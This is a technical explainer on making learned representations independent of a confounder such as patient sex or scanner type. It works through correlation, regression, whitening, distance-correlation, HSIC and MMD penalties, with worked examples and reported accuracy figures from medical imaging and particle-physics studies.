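# Making learned representations uncorrelated with a confounder, and what it costs in accuracy

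## What does it mean for a representation to carry a confounder?

Confounder-removal methods train a machine-learning model to predict one thing without relying on another that happened to accompany it in the training data. In a typical case from radiology, Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained classifiers to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. They picked the training images so that 95% showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. About half the images showed an effusion and about half showed men, so the link between sex and effusion was not visible in either count alone. But a program that recognised only the patient's sex would have labelled 95% of those images correctly.

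X is the input, here the image. Y is the label, effusion or no effusion. C is the confounder, the patient's sex. H is the representation, the vector of numbers that the model computes from X and uses to make its prediction. In this experiment H had four numbers, two for predicting effusion and two for predicting sex; in many networks it has thousands. H carries the confounder when its values are distributed differently for men and for women. This was the case after ordinary training, as a simple classifier could use the two numbers meant for effusion to predict the patient's sex with 85% accuracy, and effusion itself with only 68%.

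The usual remedy adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction loss + lambda × dependence of H on C

The prediction loss measures how badly the model predicts Y. The dependence term measures how strongly H and C are related, and the penalty weight lambda sets how much this term counts. When lambda is zero, the model is trained on the prediction loss alone. If lambda is very large, the model can satisfy the penalty by giving every patient the same H, which then carries no information about the confounder or anything else. Müller and Berens used a variant in which the penalty acts between the two halves of H.

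### Confounders, mediators and selection

Statisticians have no agreed formal definition of a confounder, as *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) points out. Traditionally, it was a variable associated with both the exposure under study and the outcome. That definition is too loose, because controlling for some such variables creates bias where there was none. The paper proposes, roughly, that a confounder is a member of a smallest sufficient set of variables, meaning a set that removes the confounding only if every variable in it is controlled for. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, mention this stricter definition in a footnote and teach the simpler one, a common cause.

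Machine learning uses the word "confounder" more broadly, for any variable that influences the input and is also associated with the label, whether through a common cause, a direct influence or data selection. In the X-ray case, patient sex is a confounder because it affects the anatomy in the image and the researchers' sampling made it correlate with effusion.

A mediator, unlike a confounder, is a step through which a cause affects the label. In an example from *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024), poverty affects diet, and diet affects the heart. Removing diet from a model of heart disease removes part of the mechanism. The two roles can be hard to separate in an image. In *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020) predicted HIV infection from brain scans. Their patients were older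 than their controls (51 against 45 on average), which makes age a confounder. But HIV also speeds up brain ageing, so some of what looks like age in a scan is an effect of the disease. A penalty that removes everything related to age also removes this effect, which is one reason to require independence from age only among cases with the same label.

Selection produces a third kind of variable, the collider, which two other variables both influence. Bashir and colleagues give the example of gum disease, which either poor plaque control or a faulty immune response can cause. Among people with the disease, good plaque control therefore suggests an immune problem, even if the two causes are unrelated in the general population. In the X-ray experiment, the collider is inclusion in the training set, which depended on sex and effusion together. Inclusion has the same value for every training image,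 so penalising it would have no effect. The penalty has to target sex instead, which the selection made correlated with effusion.

Researchers generally cannot tell from data alone which role a variable plays. Schuler and colleagues stress that they must decide this beforehand, using knowledge of the subject. This matters here because a penalty will remove a mediator as readily as a confounder.

### Why ordinary training stores the confounder

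Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model with the lowest average loss over the pooled training data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains that this assumes future data will come from the same distribution, and that the model exploits every correlation in the pooled data. The average loss does not distinguish features that indicate disease from features that indicate the patient's sex.

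Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, derive exactly what the model absorbs. Suppose that the average label is a sum of a constant, an effect of the input and an effect of the confounder:

E[Y | X, C] = b + f(X) + g(C)

The model receives only X. Under squared error its best possible prediction is the average of Y given X, which works out as

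E[Y | X] = b + f(X) + E[g(C) | X]

The last term is the average effect of the confounder among cases whose input looks like this one. If the image reveals C exactly, the model adds all of g(C) to its prediction. If the image contains no information about C, the term is a constant and does no harm. Their example is a model that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. Misuse is more common among men for social reasons, so the model predicts a higher probability of misuse for any brain that looks male, even one with no sign of the disorder.

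The confounder has to add information about the label, though. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that, during training, carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, and in deployment carries none. If a network could already detect effusion perfectly, using the patient's sex would not improve its predictions.

Whether a representation carries a confounder also depends on how easy the confounder is to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a small artificial problem in which the true signal lies in a combination of inputs and the spurious feature is simpler. The spurious feature competes with the signal during training and eventually suppresses it. The theorem covers only the case where the spurious correlation is as strong as it can be, but it suggests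 that a model can end up with the confounder instead of the signal, rather than with both.

A representation can also carry a confounder that the model hardly uses. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain microscope artefact, so it could not have learned to rely on the artefact. They then tested it on images where the artefact accompanied melanoma. A linear probe, a separate model that tries to predict the artefact from H, assigned the artefact up to 12% of the total importance, and this share rose with the correlation between artefact and melanoma in the test images. Their own method measures the share of a layer's variance that each variable explains after accounting for the other variables and the label. It assigned the artefact less than 1% in the last two layers.

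### Accuracy on familiar and on shifted data

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new cases from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data from a different distribution, which in this field usually means one where the relationship between C and Y has changed.

The program that recognises only sex scores 95% on new X-rays with the training mix. It scores 50% on a balanced set, where sex and effusion are unrelated, and 5% on an inverted set, where 95% of images show a woman with an effusion or a man without one. Müller and Berens tested their models on balanced and inverted sets of this kind, and the ordinarily trained model ranked patients no better than chance on the inverted one. They also used CheXpert's standard test set, which is not strictly in-distribution either, because it keeps the collection's own mix of sex and effusion while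 the training images had an artificial one.

### Three levels of separation

"Unrelated" can mean several things, and penalties differ in which of them they aim for. In rising order of strength:

- H and C are uncorrelated when the covariance between C and every dimension of H is zero. This rules out straight-line relations only.
- C is mean-independent of H when E[C | H] = E[C] at every value of H. Knowing H then never changes the expected value of C.
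- H and C are fully independent when H has the same distribution at every value of C. Knowing H then changes nothing at all about C.

A representation H can be uncorrelated with a confounder C and still carry information about it. Suppose C is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, standing for younger, middle-aged and older patients, and let H = C². The covariance is E[C³] − E[C]E[C²], which is zero because the positive and negative cases cancel. But H is 0 only for middle-aged patients, so it identifies them with certainty, and a test for correlation would not detect this.

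The same example also satisfies mean independence and fails only full independence. When H is 1, C is equally likely to be −1 or 1, so its expected value is 0, the same as when H is 0. Unlike the other two conditions, mean independence has a direction. Here C is mean-independent of H, but H is not mean-independent of C, because the average of H is 0 for the middle group and 1 for the others. Published methods differ in which direction they use. Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*, aim to make the expected confounder the same at every value of H, whereas Pfeuffer and colleagues analyse methods that make the expected prediction the same at every value of C.

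Adeli and colleagues prove that C is mean-independent of H exactly when C is uncorrelated with every function of H, including nonlinear ones. The harder half of the proof is showing that zero correlation with every function implies mean independence, and it uses the function E[C | H]. Its covariance with C equals its own variance, so if that covariance is zero, E[C | H] must be constant. Each dimension of H is also a function of H, so mean independence of C makes every dimension uncorrelated with C.

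A representation H can be uncorrelated with a confounder and still carry information about it. Suppose there are two scanners, coded 0 and 1, and H is one-dimensional. Every image from scanner 0 gets H = 0, while half the images from scanner 1 get −1 and half get 1. The average of H is 0 for both scanners, so the correlation is zero, but H still determines the scanner for every image.

For a confounder with two values, such as scanner type here or sex in the X-ray data, the expected value of C given H is the probability that C is 1 given H. Mean independence of C from H is therefore the same as full independence. The two can differ only for confounders with more than two values, such as age.

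### Two kinds of explained variance

Explained variance, or R², is the share of one variable's variance that a regression on another accounts for. One can regress the representation on the confounder or the confounder on the representation, and the two R² values can be very different.

Penalties built on regression usually measure how much of the variance of H the confounder explains. *Metadata Normalization* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) starts from this quantity, splitting each feature into a part that the confounder predicts and a remainder. Theoretical work on what is achievable instead measures how much of the variance of C the representation explains. For numerical labels, *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) measures this as the variance of E[C | H] and compares it with the variance of E[Y | H].

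Suppose a representation H has 100 dimensions of equal variance, where one is an exact copy of C and the other 99 are independent of C and of one another. C explains 1% of the variance of H, while H explains 100% of the variance of C. A penalty on the variance of H explained by C would therefore be small, even though C could be recovered exactly from H. By contrast, if H = C² and the regression can fit curves, C explains all of the variance of H, but H explains none of the variance of C.

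The two measures both equal the squared correlation when H has a single dimension and the regression is linear. With more dimensions, if the linear version of one measure is zero, so is the other, but a small nonzero value of one is poor evidence about the size of the other.

### Regressing out, and why deep learning needed something else

Researchers removed confounders long before deep learning. Zhao and colleagues list the standard methods: matching the groups on the confounder, stratifying the analysis, and regressing the confounder out of each measurement and keeping the remainder.

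Weber, Teplin and colleagues (2022), in *Confounds in neuroimaging*, predicted grip strength from brain scans of healthy young adults, using fixed measurements such as the thickness of cortical regions. Their combined model explained 53.6% of the variance in strength among 75 people held out for testing. When they subtracted the average for each person's sex from every brain measurement and strength score, the figure fell to 7.5%, so most of what the model had seemed to explain was the difference between the sexes. The typical error still shrank, from 7.1 points to 5.7, because the correction had also removed the large difference between men and women from the scores.

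This works because the measurements are fixed before the model is trained. A deep network instead computes its features from raw pixels and changes them at every training step, so a regression fitted at one step no longer describes the features at the next. Regressing the confounder out of the pixels doesn't solve this, because a linear model cannot capture the spatial patterns in an image, as Lu and colleagues note. Matching is still possible, but it discards cases, and deep networks need many. A method for end-to-end training has to estimate the relation between H and C repeatedly as H changes, often from the few dozen cases in a single training batch, and use that estimate to adjust the network's weights.

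## How is variance explained linearly by a confounder penalised?

The simplest penalty fits a straight-line regression of H on C in every training batch and adds the quality of the fit to the loss. For one dimension h_j of the representation and a single confounder,

R²_j = Cov(h_j, C)² / (Var(h_j) × Var(C))

and training minimises

prediction loss + lambda × (R²_1 + R²_2 + … + R²_d)

where d is the number of dimensions. With several confounders, R²_j comes from a multiple regression: it is the variance of the fitted values divided by Var(h_j).

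In a small example, four images, two from each of two scanners, have C = (−1, −1, 1, 1) and a one-dimensional representation h = (0, 1, 1, 2). The variance of C is 1, the variance of h is 0.5 and their covariance is 0.5, so the slope from regressing h on C is 0.5 and R² is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. Subtracting 0.5C from h gives (0.5, 1.5, 0.5, 1.5), which is uncorrelated with the scanner because it averages 1 for both. Its variance is 0.25, half that of h.

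The penalty supplies only a gradient, and training can reduce R² without performing this subtraction. In the example, the first gradient step raises the second value of h and lowers the third. At (0, 2, 0, 2), both scanners would average 1 and R² would be zero, but the variance of h would have doubled. Because R² is a ratio, training can lower it by adding variance unrelated to C.

This can hide a confounder without removing it. If r = (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) is the remainder from the example, a two-dimensional representation could have h_1 = 0.5C + 3r and h_2 = r. The R² is only 0.1 for the first dimension and zero for the second. But h_1 − 3h_2 equals 0.5C, so a linear classifier can recover the scanner perfectly.

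An alternative that takes less computation penalises the squared covariance of each dimension with C, without dividing by the variances. But the network can lower this penalty just by shrinking h. If it multiplies h by 0.1, the squared covariance falls from 0.25 to 0.0025, while R² stays at 0.5. The next layer can multiply its weights by ten to make the same predictions as before, and h still contains just as much information about C.

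### Chance correlation in small batches

In a small batch, R² is above zero even when H and C are unrelated. After centring, the n values of a feature form a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and k linearly independent confounders span k of those dimensions. R² is the share of the vector's squared length that lies in the confounders' subspace, and for a vector pointing in a random direction it averages k/(n − 1). With three confounders and a batch of 32, the expected R² is 3/31, or about 0.10. Summed over a representation with 100 dimensions, the penalty averages nearly 10 when it should be zero. A batch of 1,000 lowers the expected R² per dimension to 0.003.

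Subtracting k/(n − 1) from the measured R² makes the reported number more accurate but does not affect training, because a constant has no gradient. The usual adjusted R² does not help either, because it only shifts and rescales the raw R². In both cases, the gradient still pushes the network away from whatever pattern C happened to form in that batch. The remedies are larger batches or an estimate that carries over from one batch to the next, and much of the work on linear removal since 2021 has been about such estimates.

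### Subtracting the linear effect inside the network

Lu and colleagues use a layer, called metadata normalisation, instead of a penalty. It regresses each feature on the confounder and passes on only the remainder, as in the subtraction of 0.5C above. The regression slope depends on two quantities. The first is how the confounders vary and covary, which doesn't depend on the network, so they compute it once from the whole training set. The second is the average product of confounder and feature, which changes as the network learns, so they estimate it again in each batch. For new cases, the layer uses a running average of the slopes from training. It also needs each case's confounder value, which a model trained with a penalty does not.

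When the confounder C is correlated with the label, a plain subtraction would also remove some of the feature's information about the label. Lu and colleagues therefore regress each feature on C and the label together, and subtract only C's part.

The layer was tested on 2,000 artificial images in two groups. In each image, the strength of two blobs is the true signal and the strength of a third is the confounder. Both range from 1 to 4 in one group and 3 to 6 in the other. A classifier that uses only the signal has to guess when the signal is between 3 and 4, which happens in a third of the images, so its accuracy cannot exceed 83.3%. A classifier that also uses the confounder has to guess only when both are between 3 and 4, and can reach 94.4%. An ordinary network scored 94.1%. With the new layer after each convolution and the first dense layer, accuracy was 89.5% at a batch size of 200,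 82.8% at 1,000 and 83.4% at 2,000. So the method removed the confounder almost entirely, but only with batches far larger than most image networks use.

The results on real data were more mixed. On brain scans from three studies, average accuracy across four diagnostic groups rose from 37.8% to 47.5%. The model correctly classified more of the healthy controls (41.7%, up from 8.3%) but fewer of the people with HIV and no cognitive impairment (32.4%, down from 63.0%).

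To get rid of the dependence on batch size, Vento, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models*, turned the slopes into trainable parameters. They start from two nested problems: the network minimises the prediction loss on the remainders, while the slopes minimise the squared size of those remainders. They then add the two objectives together with a weight:

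prediction loss + weight × squared size of (h − slope × C)

Despite its form, this second term serves only to fit the slopes and does not penalise dependence. If the network's own weights were also trained to minimise it, training would push them towards features that the confounder explains well, since these leave small remainders. Training therefore alternates between two steps. It first freezes the network and adjusts the slopes to reduce the second term, then freezes the slopes and adjusts the network to reduce the prediction loss alone. Each step has its own learning rate, so the weight balancing the two terms is not needed.

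On 1,262 brain scans, with site, age and sex as confounders, the penalty version had an accuracy of about 51% at every batch size from 20 to 240, while the accuracy of metadata normalisation rose from 41.2% at a batch size of 20 to 46.2% at 240. At a batch size of 20, the average correlation between the model's outputs and age was 0.43 with ordinary training, 0.24 with metadata normalisation and 0.21 with the penalty version. Metadata normalisation removed slightly more of the correlation with site. Vento and colleagues also put a standardising step before the first two layers of the penalty version and mention none for the original metadata normalisation, which may explain some of the gap in accuracy.

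Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, went back to exact regression but update it case by case. The layer stores the slope b and a number P, which starts large and shrinks as evidence accumulates. For one confounder, each new case changes them as follows:

1. Compute the error of the current regression, e = h − bC.
2. Compute the gain, K = PC / (1 + PC²).
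3. Replace b with b + Ke, and P with P − KCP.

With fixed features, b quickly approaches the slope from a regression on all cases so far. In a network the features keep changing, so old cases contribute values from an earlier version of the network. Shah and colleagues accept this as an approximation and report that it works well in practice. Like Lu and colleagues, they include the label in the regression and subtract only the confounder's contribution.

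The method has a parameter, also called lambda, that is added to P to keep noisy data from making the updates unstable. It was at most 0.0001 in the main experiments and zero in two of them. Since the gain is proportional to P, adding lambda should also keep the slope updating after the layer has seen many cases. Unlike a penalty weight, this lambda does not trade accuracy against removal. Varying it hardly changed accuracy, and larger values removed somewhat more of the confounder.

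Shah and colleagues repeated the blob experiment with 2,048 images and 100 runs per setting. The table shows how far each method's accuracy was from the ideal 83.3%, in percentage points.

| Batch size | 2 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.6 |
| Metadata normalisation | 8.1 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Penalty version | 4.7 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
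| Recursive version | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The recursive version is clearly better with small batches but has no consistent advantage with large ones. With two cases per batch, metadata normalisation made the features depend on the confounder more than ordinary training did. The squared distance correlation, which also detects nonlinear dependence and is zero only under independence, was 0.98 or higher in both groups, against about 0.4 for ordinary training. This is probably because subtracting a badly wrong multiple of C adds C to the features.

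Their largest test with fixed data used 10,686 brain scans of children, with sex as the label and a pubertal development score as the confounder, since girls of that age are further along in puberty than boys. The batch size was 128, the largest that fitted in memory.

- Ordinary training had an accuracy of 86.9% and a squared distance correlation of 0.022 among girls.
- Metadata normalisation had 87.6% and 0.062, so it increased the dependence.
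- The penalty version had 86.4% and 0.011.
- The recursive version had 85.1% and 0.009.
- Regressing the confounder out of the pixels beforehand had 84.9% and 0.024, so it lost accuracy and removed nothing.

Among boys, the penalty version removed more of the correlation than the recursive one, leaving 0.003 against 0.010. All these correlations were small to begin with, so the experiment is better evidence of how the methods rank than of how much accuracy would fall when correcting for a strong confounder.

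The other experiments concern continual learning, where data arrive in stages and the confounding changes between them. In one artificial series, both the signal and the confounder changed over five stages. Average accuracy ended 28 percentage points from the ideal with ordinary training, 5 with the penalty version and 2 with the recursive one. On 3,880 scans from an Alzheimer's study, with age and sex as confounders, the recursive layer reduced the squared distance correlation from 0.20–0.25 to 0.05–0.09, depending on the diagnosis.

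The results on 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, with age as the confounder, were less clear. One recursive layer just before the output reduced the squared distance correlation from 0.086 to 0.048 and accuracy from 71% to 69%. Adding more layers inside every block of the network lowered accuracy to between 53% and 55% and reduced the correlation less. The score for performance on stages not yet seen also fell, from 0.51 to 0.40, although the method is meant to make models transfer better.

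### Whitening the features

Whitening multiplies the centred features by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, which gives every dimension a variance of 1 and removes the linear correlation between dimensions. In *Controllable Feature Whitening for Hyperparameter-Free Bias Mitigation* (2025), Cho, Cho and colleagues train a network on the label in the ordinary way and freeze it, and train a second network to predict the confounder. They join the features of the two networks, whiten them together, split them again, and train a linear classifier for the label on the first half only. As the second half comes to predict the confounder, the first half loses its linear correlation with the features used for that prediction.

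The method has no penalty term and so no penalty weight lambda. It removes correlation with features that predict C rather than with C itself, so its success depends on how well the second network learns those features. It also needs a mixing coefficient, because its covariance matrix combines the one from the training data with one that gives every combination of label and confounder equal weight. This coefficient determines how much label information is kept. Cho and colleagues chose 0.25 after comparing values on one dataset of faces and used it for all the others, which is why they call the method hyperparameter-free.

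In that dataset, young women and old men make up 99.5% of the training images and the label is age. Accuracy on young men and old women rose from 56.2% with ordinary training to 79.8%. The choice of 0.25 was based on this dataset, so results on others are better evidence. On celebrity photographs with blond hair as the label and sex as the confounder, accuracy in the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 16.5% to 84.0% with a small network and from 47.2% to 91.0% with a larger one. With heavy make-up as the label, a harder case, accuracy on images that go against the correlation rose from 33.8% to 60.9%. Accuracy averaged over balanced groups rose only from 62.0% to 65.4%, and a competing method reached 75.9%.

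These gains came from a frozen network that ordinary training had already biased. Its representation therefore contained the information needed for better predictions, but the original classifier gave that information too little weight.

Any rotation of whitened features is still white, so many whitening matrices are possible, and the choice between them also affects accuracy. On the faces, two standard exact whitening transforms gave balanced accuracies of 74.1% and 83.8%. They mix the original features differently, so the half given to the classifier contains different information.

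### When no linear predictor can recover the confounder

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that, when a confounder C has a finite number of categories, such as scanner types, no linear predictor of C from H does better than a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if the average of H is the same in every category. This is equivalent to every dimension of H having zero covariance with every category's 0/1 indicator. If C is coded by these indicators, an R² of zero in every dimension therefore guarantees that no linear predictor does better than a constant guess. If three scanners are instead coded as 1, 2 and 3, an R² of zero is not enough, because the average of H can still differ between scanners.

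For a linear predictor and a convex loss, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss within a category is at least the loss at that category's average H. If all categories have the same average H, this lower bound is the loss of a predictor that gives everyone the same output, so no linear predictor can do better than the best constant. Conversely, suppose a constant is the best linear predictor under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Then the derivative of the average loss with respect to the weights on H must be zero at that constant, which forces the categories' averages to be equal.

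The condition about convex losses matters in practice. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the group averages are equal. It measures ranking with the AUROC, the chance that a random member of one group scores above a random member of the other. Suppose h is 0, 0, 0 for one scanner and −2, 1, 1 for the other. Both average zero, but an image from the second scanner has the higher value two times out of three. A cut-off at 0.5 correctly identifies the scanner for five of the six images. For a numerical confounder such as age, the theorem holds only for squared error.

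Belrose and colleagues also derive the smallest linear edit that makes a finished representation meet the condition. It whitens H, removes the directions that correlate with C and undoes the whitening. For a confounder with two values, this deletes at most one direction. Unlike metadata normalisation, the edit can be applied to new cases without knowing C, but it can remove more of the representation. In the four-image example, the only linear function of h that is uncorrelated with the scanner is a constant, so the edit removes all the variance, whereas subtracting 0.5C kept half of it. With many dimensions the loss is usually small. On short biographies represented by the language model BERT, the edit reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

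The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. In *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, Chaibub Neto (2020) coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour matched the label 98% of the time, trained a network, and subtracted colour's linear effect from its last 16 features. A logistic regression on the adjusted features kept its accuracy as the match between colour and label weakened and then reversed in the test images. A random forest on the same features lost accuracy, and its predictions were still correlated with colour among images with the same label. Linear removal is therefore best placed directly before a linear output layer, because if it is applied earlier in the network, the remaining layers can use whatever nonlinear traces of the confounder are left.

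### Shrinking a direction without deleting it

A penalty with a moderate lambda usually leaves some of the confounder in place. Whether this partial removal changes any predictions depends on the final classifier. Suppose training shrinks one direction of H by a factor e, so that a value h becomes eh. A linear classifier that gave h the weight v can make the same predictions with v/e. If nothing limits the size of its weights, it will do so, and the shrinking won't change its predictions.

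With ridge regularisation, which adds a multiple ρ of the squared weights to the loss, the larger weight raises the penalty from ρv² to ρv²/e². Shrinking a direction to e times its size is thus the same as multiplying its ridge penalty by 1/e². At e = 0.1 the penalty on using that direction is a hundred times as large, and the penalty on directions at right angles to it is unchanged. Yao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization*, prove that the equivalence is exact for any loss. The equivalence also applies to the covariance penalty, which a network can satisfy by shrinking H. The covariance penalty is pointless if the final layer can freely grow its weights, but has some effect under weight decay, the usual name for ridge regularisation in deep learning.

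Yao and colleagues checked this with artificial data in which a spurious feature had a correlation of 0.9 with the label in training and none in testing. Shrinking the spurious direction reduced the test error when the ridge strength ρ was moderate, but made almost no difference when ρ was one millionth. It also did little when ρ was very large, because the classifier could then hardly use any feature. The error rose when the shrunken direction also carried the true signal.

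Their evidence from trained networks fits the theory less well. They used an adversary to shrink the directions that distinguish environments in a benchmark of artificial graphs, then fitted linear classifiers with different amounts of regularisation. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points at the strongest setting and did not change at a middle one, as the theory would suggest. But it also rose, by 1.4 and 2.4 points, when regularisation was weak, where shrinking alone should have no effect. Training against an adversary probably changed the representation in other ways too, and with three runs per setting some of the difference may be noise.

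## How are nonlinear traces of a confounder penalised?

An R² penalty has no effect when H depends on C but has no linear correlation with it. In the earlier example of H = C², three patients with C = (−1, 0, 1) have H = (1, 0, 1). The correlation is 0, even though H is 0 only for the patient with C = 0.

Nonlinear dependence on a confounder can be penalised in two ways. Distance correlation, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compare every pair of cases in a batch. Mutual information neural estimation (MINE) and adversarial training use a second network, trained to find the dependence.

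### Distance correlation

Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, proposed a measure built from the distances between cases. For a batch of n cases, the calculation has four steps:

1. Write down the distance in C between every two cases, and likewise the distance in H.
2. From each entry in the two tables, subtract its row mean and its column mean, and add the table's overall mean. Call the results A and B.
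3. Average the products A × B over all n² entries. This is the squared distance covariance.
4. Divide by the square root of (average of A²) × (average of B²).

For the three patients, the first two steps give:

| | C = (−1, 0, 1) | H = (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Distances, row by row | (0, 1, 2), (1, 0, 1), (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) |
| Row means | 1, 2/3, 1 | 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 |
| Overall mean | 8/9 | 4/9 |
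| Centred entries, times 9 | (−10, 2, 8), (2, −4, 2), (8, 2, −10) | (−2, 4, −2), (4, −8, 4), (−2, 4, −2) |

The products average 8/81, and the squares average 40/81 for C and 16/81 for H. The squared distance correlation is therefore 8/√(40 × 16), or about 0.32.

In the whole population, distance correlation is zero only if H and C are independent, provided that both have a finite mean. The proof uses characteristic functions, which describe a distribution by the average of e^(itH) at each frequency t. Two variables are independent exactly when their joint characteristic function equals the product of their separate ones. The squared distance covariance is a weighted integral of the squared difference between the joint function and that product. Multiplying H by a constant does not change distance correlation, so a network cannot lower this penalty by shrinking H.

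Each table has about 1,000 entries for a batch of 32 and 4.2 million for a batch of 2,048. This size is usually manageable, and bias is the more serious problem. *On independence testing using the (partial) distance correlation* (2025) points out that in small samples the measure is above zero on average even when the variables are independent. The excess can be large when H has many dimensions, because random points in a high-dimensional space are all nearly the same distance apart. If the distances in H are exactly equal and half the batch comes from each of two scanners, the formula gives 1/√(n − 1) however the scanner labels are arranged, which is 0.18 for 32 cases and 0.02 for 2,048.

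*Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* (2013) removes the bias from the squared distance covariance by changing the denominators in the centring step and leaving out each case's distance to itself. The corrected version needs at least four cases and, as *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) notes, can be slightly negative. Unlike the correction to R², it changes the gradient, because the bias it removes depends on the distances in H.

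High dimensions cause a second problem, which the correction does not solve. *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension* (2019) found that with many dimensions and few cases, distance covariance approximately measures only linear dependence. The paper's remedy is to sum distance covariances computed one dimension at a time. But this can miss a confounder that H encodes in a combination of dimensions, for example when two dimensions have the same sign for one scanner and opposite signs for the other.

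Kasieczka and Shih (2020), in *DisCo Fever*, used distance correlation as a penalty in particle physics. Their networks separated jets (sprays of particles) produced by W bosons from ordinary background jets. The confounder was the jet's mass. Physicists often estimate the background from neighbouring masses, and a classifier that depends on mass distorts this estimate. Kasieczka and Shih penalised dependence between the network's output and mass among background jets only. They trained with batches of 2,048 and tried values of lambda from 0 to 600.

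At the same level of independence from mass, the penalty rejected about as much background as an adversarially trained network. It added one setting, lambda, whereas the adversary more than doubled the number. The bias correction made no practical difference at this batch size. The output and the mass are both single numbers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the penalty would work on representations with thousands of dimensions. *ABCDisCo* (2020), which applies the method to pairs of classifiers, warns that too large a lambda dominates training and ruins classification.

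### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

HSIC, which *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (2005) introduced, replaces distances with similarities. A function called a kernel gives the similarity of two cases. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²/σ²), which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for cases much further apart than the width σ. With a kernel k for H and a kernel l for C,

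HSIC = E[k(H, H′) l(C, C′)] + E[k(H, H′)] × E[l(C, C′)] − 2E[k(H, H′) l(C, C″)]

where (H, C), (H′, C′) and (H″, C″) are three independently drawn cases. On a batch, the calculation is the same as for distance covariance: centre the two tables of similarities and average the products. It also takes n² entries per table.

With Gaussian kernels, HSIC is zero only when the two variables are independent. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013) proved in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* that distance covariance is a form of HSIC with kernels built from distances.

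HSIC's weakness is that it depends on the kernel width, σ. For the three patients, HSIC is 0.048 when σ is 1 for both kernels, against 0.137 if H were an exact copy of C. When σ is 10, the two values are 0.0000003 and 0.00017. Widening the kernels reduces HSIC much more for the curved relation than for the copy, which is a linear relation. Székely and colleagues explain that measures of this type come to depend only on the ordinary correlation when the data are small compared with the scale of the weighting, and they chose the weights in distance covariance to avoid this. A very narrow kernel also fails, because each case is then similar only to itself and the gradient disappears.

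In *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues set σ to the median distance between cases, which is now a common rule. *Testing mutual independence in high dimension via distance covariance* (2016) found that this rule works well with few dimensions but less well with many, where a larger σ sometimes detected much more. But a larger σ also brings HSIC closer to a linear measure, so there may be no good setting when H is high-dimensional.

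HSIC is also harder to use with small batches. Gretton and colleagues show that when H and C are independent, HSIC computed on a batch of n cases averages (1 − s)(1 − t)/n, where s and t are the average similarities between different cases in H and in C. They also tested HSIC on pairs of vectors that were dependent but uncorrelated. The test missed weak dependence, and with 128 cases and two-dimensional vectors it also performed poorly at detecting strong dependence.

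### Maximum mean discrepancy

If C defines groups, such as two scanners, a penalty can compare the distribution of H in one group with its distribution in the other:

MMD² = E[k(H₀, H₀′)] + E[k(H₁, H₁′)] − 2E[k(H₀, H₁)]

Here H₀ and H₀′ come from different images taken with scanner 0, and H₁ and H₁′ from different images taken with scanner 1. If the kernel is the product of its two inputs, MMD² is the squared distance between the group averages of H, which is a linear penalty. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² is zero only if H has the same distribution in both groups, which means H is independent of the scanner.

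In the earlier example, H was 0 for scanner 0 and −1 or 1 with equal probability for scanner 1. With σ = 1, the three expectations are 1, 0.51 and 0.37, so MMD² is 1 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.77.

The network can lower MMD² without removing any information about the scanner. If it multiplies H by 0.1 and σ stays at 1, MMD² falls to 0.0003, though H still determines the scanner. HSIC with a fixed width has the same flaw, and recomputing σ from the median distance in each batch prevents it. *Learning Invariant Representations using Inverse Contrastive Loss* (Akash, Lokhande and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case, where every input gets the same H and MMD is exactly zero. The paper's alternative loss pulls together cases with different confounder values and pushes apart cases with the same value, which discourages this collapse.

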